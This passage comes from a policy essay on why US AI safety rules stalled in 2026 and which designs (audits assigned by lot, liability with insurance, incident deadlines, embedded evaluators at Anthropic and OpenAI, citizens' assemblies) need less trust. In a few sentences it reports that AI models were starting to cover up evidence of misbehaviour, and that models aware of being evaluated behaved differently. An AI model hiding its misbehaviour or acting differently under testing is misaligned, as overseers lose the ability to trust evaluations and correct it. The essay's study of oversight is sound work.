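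The industry has also changed its position. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report from June in which executives at frontier companies complained about the administration they had expected to leave them alone. It had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. The executives thought this improvised oversight was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, and they wanted formal rules instead. Companies can want predictable regulation for ordinary commercial reasons, much as the Canadian companies that defended the industrial carbon price did, without fearing extinction or planning to crush startups.

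Money and the accusation partly overlap as explanations. Leading the Future spent part of its budget spreading the charge that Anthropic had bought Bores. A donor who wants to block a bill can pay for advertisements about jobs, China or a sinister rival, and will presumably choose whichever message works.

Trump had opposed most AI oversight since revoking Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his most consistent argument was competition with China. That argument may matter less to voters. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 percent wanted the country to slow AI development to make it safe even if China got ahead. Competition with China also doesn't explain why the administration restricted some American companies while refusing to write general rules. Trump's remark about a strong and smart president fits that pattern better, since he seems to object less to controlling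 AI companies than to having to follow a set procedure.

Party control matters a great deal in Washington, where Trump can veto any bill, but it doesn't explain the rest of the record very well. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it, Republican senators helped defeat a moratorium that Trump's allies wanted, and House Democrats rejected a draft that one of their colleagues had co-written.

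The crowded agenda is a strong explanation for September's stalemate. Members of Congress were about seven weeks from an election, and Democrats were campaigning mainly on the cost of living. Hashim and colleagues report that the pollster David Shor found AI ranked 22nd among voters' issues. Few legislators will spend the weeks before an election negotiating the details of model testing when their own party can't agree on a policy. The excuse will be weaker in January, after an election in which so many voters said AI mattered to them.

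### Did the accusation decide any of these cases?

The accusation decided the outcome for a bill only if someone with the power to change it was willing to act but held back because she believed the accusation or feared voters who did. The other explanations must also be insufficient without it. Good evidence would be a legislator who switched sides and gave the accusation as her reason, or private messages showing that it was her reason. The public record contains no such evidence for any of these bills.

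| Case | Reason that the decision-makers gave | Likely part of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | It judged models by size and ignored how people used them | Small. Newsom accepted the danger |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | It protects the public and lets the industry grow | None that mattered. It passed anyway |
| RAISE Act, signed in weaker form in 2025 | It matches California's law while Washington lags | Small. Industry pressure explains the changes better |
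| Moratorium on state laws, defeated in 2025 | It left children, artists and states unprotected | Distrust of companies helped to defeat it |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, rejected by House Democrats in June 2026 | It blocked state laws | None visible |
| Federal rules, September 2026 | The danger is a hoax, and rules would help China | Possible, but Trump had opposed oversight since 2025 |

September 2026 comes closest to a case in which the accusation of regulatory capture stopped new rules. Trump himself used the language of conspiracy, Sacks told the companies what he would conclude if they did not slow down, and Johnson repeated part of the argument. But neither Trump nor Sacks had been about to support the companies' proposals anyway. Trump was not obviously bowing to public opinion either, since Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60 percent of the electorate, and 65 percent of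 swing voters, thought that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. He would probably have resisted new rules even if nobody had mentioned regulatory capture, because he had other reasons, including China and his dislike of Biden's policies.

The refusal of an antitrust waiver is a narrower case, in which suspicion mattered more. Sacks opposed the waiver because he feared a cartel, and he needed no other reason. However, he chairs an advisory council and has no power to grant or deny such a waiver, and many people who accept that AI is dangerous would hesitate to let four competitors coordinate without supervision.

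The accusation may have had more influence on how legislators wrote their bills. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold spares startups most of the law's duties, which weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted the law to shut them out. A legislator who expects that claim has reason to exempt small companies from the start and to avoid licences, which can protect companies that already hold them. These choices make a law easier to defend, but they would leave a gap if a small company trained a very dangerous model.

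The accusation could also matter more in 2027 than it has so far. Hickenlooper's letter says that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven, along with two-thirds of the House. Sacks or Trump could therefore block a bill by giving a few nervous Republicans a reason to vote no, without convincing the public that AI safety is a scheme.

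## Rules that can work when companies and officials are distrusted

A safety bill is harder to attack as a scheme if voters don't have to trust the people behind it. How much trust a rule requires depends on whose claims people must accept, who can check those claims, and who could capture the rule. The table compares eight designs on these three points.

| Design | Whose word people must take | Who can check it | Who could capture it |
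|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | The company's | Anyone who can compare the plan with the company's conduct | The company, by writing a vague plan |
| Incident reports with deadlines | The company's, that it has reported everything | Employees and victims | The company, by reading "incident" narrowly |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee's | Investigators and courts | Rivals or campaigners who recruit unhappy staff |
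| Independent audits | The auditor's | A second auditor | Whoever chooses and pays the auditor |
| Liability with insurance | The court's and the insurer's | Each side's lawyers and experts | Companies that win a cap on damages |
| Fixed rules | The test designer's | Anyone who can repeat the test | Whoever writes the test |
| Size thresholds | The company's accountants' | Tax officials | Firms that lobby over where the line falls |
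| Citizens' assemblies | The members' | Anyone who watches the hearings | Whoever picks the agenda and the experts |

Every design still requires people to trust somebody. Other industries have tried all eight, with mixed results.

### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Journalists, rivals and prosecutors can compare the precautions a company publishes with its conduct. American factories have had to disclose their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. But the companies supplied those figures. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that for some chemicals, including lead, the air had improved less than the companies' reports implied.

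A plan can also promise far more than the company can do. BP told American regulators that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of spilled oil a day in the Gulf of Mexico. When its Deepwater Horizon well leaked about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak in 2010, skimming ships removed only about 3 percent of the oil. BP's plan also listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the wildlife at risk, so it seems that nobody had read it carefully. Many Canadians missed a carbon rebate on their own tax returns, so most voters won't read an AI company's safety plan either. The plan therefore has to be specific enough for a reporter or a rival's engineer to catch the company breaking it.

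Deadlines for reporting incidents help because lateness is easier to prove than carelessness. From January 2027, Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Who receives the report also matters. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a pilot who does so within ten days usually escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA has collected more than two million reports since 1976.

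Hospitals have done much worse. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that staff had reported only about 14 percent of the cases in which care harmed Medicare patients. They often left out an event because they didn't think it had to be reported. AI companies have a further problem, because an AI may hide what it did and a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, warned in October 2026 that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

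Employees can expose what a company leaves out. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent. But of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result.

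State AI laws differ in how they protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes stronger duties for companies in Illinois to run internal whistleblower channels. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, whereas California lets employees sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's approach depends less on trust in officials, since an employee can go to court even if the attorney general is reluctant to act against a large local company.

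### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies choose and pay the people who judge them. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers, who could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a grade. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

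The housing crash would have made honest ratings look wrong too, so those downgrades don't prove that the fees were to blame. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found better evidence in an earlier period. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. The gap disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers, and its ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as for bonds expected to bring in higher fees.

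Economists have tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

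- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditors.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, but 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

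The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings, under which a board would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea but never set up such a board. Companies that benefit from choosing who evaluates them will fight to keep that choice.

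An auditor in Gujarat could measure emissions with a probe in a chimney, and another engineer could repeat the measurement a few weeks later. AI evaluators have no equivalent for the risk of losing control of a model. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science, since companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it can be hard to tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to pass. Even if better incentives make auditors report what they find, they will still need a way to measure this risk.

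### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Illinois passed the first American law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 makes developers publish, and update every year, a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Auditors check whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to need one.

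Under the law, the developer hires its own auditor, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. This is the law's weak point, and Duflo and colleagues found the same one in Gujarat. Carahsoft's summary adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That rules out owning the developer's shares, but an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

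Another limit is that the company writes the framework, so an auditor may confirm that the company followed it without judging whether it was any good. Even so, a public framework with an annual audit leaves a company less free to ignore its promises than a public framework alone.

The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and copies go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Readers therefore have to trust someone else about the redacted parts. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. For the largest developers it is trivial, and the embarrassment of a bad audit may deter them more.

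Illinois could fix the main problem within its existing regime by assigning auditors to developers by lot. Developers already pay assessments that fund the regime, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A larger assessment could pay for the auditors. The state has a year to make this change before the first audits.

Federal law could supersede these state rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure that lets developers meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules, if the state finds those rules equivalent or stricter. This addresses the complaint about 50 different sets of state rules while keeping the audits.

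### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have acted ahead of Illinois. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access to its systems. It wrote that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

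Three weeks later METR published a test of how this works. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

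METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. This right is valuable because it stops a company from hiding its redactions, but it doesn't let anyone check the conclusions.

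A British parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter of 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". She said the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Someone who wants AI to slow down should take the second reason seriously, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, and a suspicious reader cannot tell whether the concern is sincere. A public body that could read the full report and confirm that the redactions were fair would reduce this problem.

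METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports had inadequate evidence for its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that some models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would probably have left those findings out. Still, both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when the two disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

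Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. These are good objections, and only a law could resolve the last one. Funding is less of a problem, since METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

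OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail and says they are "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on their requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings.

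The last restriction could matter a lot. If AI is speeding up AI research, models that the public has never used may be doing most of this work. Voters would learn nothing about those models from a clean report on the released ones.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also let OpenAI redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined,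 but an auditor that its client might buy may have a conflict of interest.

Critics told NPR that the access was too limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The rule about conversations is the most worrying, because employees have exposed many corporate frauds and an engineer is unlikely to confide in an assessor if her employer will hear about it first.

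Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often allow this so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is reasonable if it has a fixed limit, since a company that can keep asking for more time has something close to a veto over publication.

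| | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Chance | The company | The company | The company, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays | A central fund | The company | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce, with computing and workspace from OpenAI |
| Can the company end it? | No | No | Yes | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any sequel |

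The company chooses the auditor in all three AI arrangements. METR and Transluce take no fee, which makes them more independent than the auditors Illinois will allow. But the Illinois auditors will have more secure access, because state law requires the developer to let an auditor in.

### Liability and insurance

Liability requires less trust in regulators because no official has to decide beforehand whether a model is safe. Victims sue after the harm, and each side can challenge the other's evidence in court. Sacks, Lina Khan and Senator Van Hollen all support liability.

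Compulsory insurance makes liability affect a company before any harm occurs, as well as after. Suppose an insurer thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the insurer can cut the price by $5 million a year, so the company saves money if the safeguard costs less than that. Voters don't have to trust the insurer's good intentions, because the insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger.

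Under workplace insurance in the United States, employers with more injuries paid higher premiums, at least if they were large enough for insurers to judge their individual records. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would have been about a third higher without this insurance. Their estimate comes from a statistical model, not an experiment. Insurers also had data on many thousands of injuries a year to set premiums, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

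The bigger problem with liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. American law limits the nuclear industry's liability for one accident to about $16 billion, which operators cover through insurance and a shared pool. Beyond that limit, victims depend on the government. An accident can cost far more. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion. Liability works even less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim and an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk. It should therefore work best for harms that are costly enough to deter a company but that the company could still pay for.

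### Fixed rules and size thresholds

People who distrust officials may prefer a rule that leaves officials nothing to decide. For example, a rule could bar developers from releasing any model that fails a published test, whatever the head of an agency thinks of the developer. A fixed rule also makes favouritism easier to spot, because anyone can see whether two companies with the same result were treated the same.

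Duflo and the same colleagues found that assigning inspections at random can make them less effective. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which they doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and had the extra visits assigned at random. The factories obeyed the pollution rules only slightly more. Inspectors who chose for themselves had concentrated on the factories they suspected, and the economists estimated that such visits cut pollution three times as much as random ones. Random assignment had helped in the auditing experiment by stopping factories from choosing their auditors, but here it stopped inspectors from using what they knew about the factories.

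Companies can also design a product to pass a fixed test. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models may do something similar without anyone intending it. Apollo Research reports that in its work with OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behaviour. A safety test that stays the same for years would probably stop measuring safety.

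Size thresholds are a simple answer to the accusation that safety laws crush startups, but some firms stay below them to avoid the rules. Many French labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size and estimated that the rules cost firms above it the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

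Companies also lobby to change the thresholds at which rules apply. In 2015 Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the size at which banks automatically faced stricter rules. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. His bank failed in March 2023, a few months after reporting about $209 billion in assets. The threshold was not the only cause, because supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they knew about.

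An AI developer's annual revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because investors can fund an enormous training run before the company sells anything. The amount of computing used in training is a better guide, though a fixed threshold will catch fewer capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing. A law could apply to any developer that exceeds a set threshold for either revenue or computing.

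### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. It could suit people who distrust both politicians and companies, because its members serve only temporarily and have no political or corporate careers to protect.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, an issue its politicians had avoided for years. The assembly had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. That looked radical at the time, but in May 2018, 66 percent of voters backed removing the constitutional ban. The assembly itself may have persuaded few voters, but it showed politicians that informed citizens would support a more liberal law than they had assumed.

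A citizens' assembly that the government ignores may leave people more cynical than having none. In France, President Macron set up a climate assembly after the yellow vest protests and promised to send its work on "without a filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals, but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how it treated their proposals.

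An assembly is too slow to judge individual models. It could decide questions that aren't technical, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and who should bear the losses from delay, and leave specialists to measure the risk. This would partly answer the complaint about technocracy. The organisers could still steer the result by choosing the speakers, so critics such as Sacks and Stoller should each nominate some.

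### Redesigning a licence

Licensing is the proposal most open to the charge of regulatory capture. Under a hypothetical federal law, every developer of a powerful model would need a licence before release. The developer would pay an auditor $4 million and send the confidential report to a panel of experts, some of whom used to work in the industry. Five developers would apply for 12 licences a year. A critic would say, with some justification, that the big companies had chosen their own judges and priced out everybody else. An audit would cost 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 0.67 percent for one that earns $600 million.

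An agency could choose each developer's auditor by lot from a pool of qualified firms without ties to that developer. The developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. But a new auditor has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three extra weeks for each of 12 models a year, the change would add 36 weeks of delay a year across the industry. More outsiders would also learn each company's secrets, and the pool may be very small at first, since few people outside the companies can do this work.

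The next change is to fund the audits through a levy on developers' revenue instead of having developers pay auditors directly. The 12 audits cost $48 million, and having a second team repeat three of them at $2 million each brings the total to $54 million. If the five developers together earn $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.054 percent covers it. The large company pays $21.6 million and the small one $324,000. This removes the advantage that flat fees gave the large company, but it also removes one of the company's reasons for supporting the law. In Yandle's terms, the "Baptists," who support the law on principle, lose a "bootlegger," who supports it for profit. Congress could also cut the fund's money later, which it couldn't do when developers paid auditors directly.

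The last change is to have the auditor itself publish its report, 30 days after the agency's decision. A developer that wants something removed has to persuade a judge, who reads the full text and publishes the reason for each redaction. Voters then need to trust the judge instead of the developer. The drawbacks are that some secrets will reach rivals or criminals by mistake, and that developers may write less down if they expect outsiders to read it.

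Even the redesigned licence could fail if the stakes were high enough. The second team repeats a quarter of the audits, so if a dishonest auditor who gets caught loses $20 million of future work, the expected cost of lying is $5 million. A developer that would lose $200 million from a month's delay could easily pay the auditor more than that. Gujarat's factories had much less at stake. An AI law would need heavier penalties, including prison for bribery, and a ban on auditors working for the developer for some years afterwards. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

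The law could replace the panel with a fixed rule that grants the licence whenever a model passes the test, but the panel might notice a danger that the test misses. A compromise is to let the panel block a passing model for up to 60 days if it publishes its reasons. After that, only a court could extend the ban. This still gives officials some power to abuse, though much less than an open-ended licence does.

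### When any auditor is part of the plot

Someone convinced that AI risk warnings are a plot can dismiss all of this. They can say that an auditor who finds a danger is helping the companies frighten people, and that one who finds none has been paid off. Random selection won't reassure them if they think every candidate is part of the plot.

In 2021 the Republicans who ran Arizona's state senate tried letting sceptics do the audit. They hired Cyber Ninjas, a company whose chief executive had spread claims of election fraud, to recount the 2020 presidential vote in the state's largest county. Supporters of Donald Trump paid for most of the work. The recount found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official result. Trump kept saying that the election had been stolen, and many of his supporters still believed it.

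So even an auditor from their own side may not convince the people who call the warnings a marketing stunt. But a law doesn't need to persuade everyone. Only a minority of Americans call the warnings that, some presumably without much conviction, and a large majority already supports independent safety standards. An audit most needs to convince undecided legislators, judges, and employees wondering whether it is worth reporting a problem.

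Critics like Gyges also differ from determined believers because they give reasons that a better law could address. His include METR's social ties and Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access. One can ask anyone who dismisses an auditor which auditor would change their mind, and how it should be chosen and paid. If they name one, the agency could add that firm to the pool for repeat tests.

This is risky because a hostile tester might leak secrets or invent a failure. To guard against invented failures, the agency should accept a result only if another team can reproduce it, which raises Cotra's problem again. Until evaluators have tests of dangerous behaviour that independent teams can repeat, critics and defenders of AI companies will still be arguing partly about whose judgement to trust.
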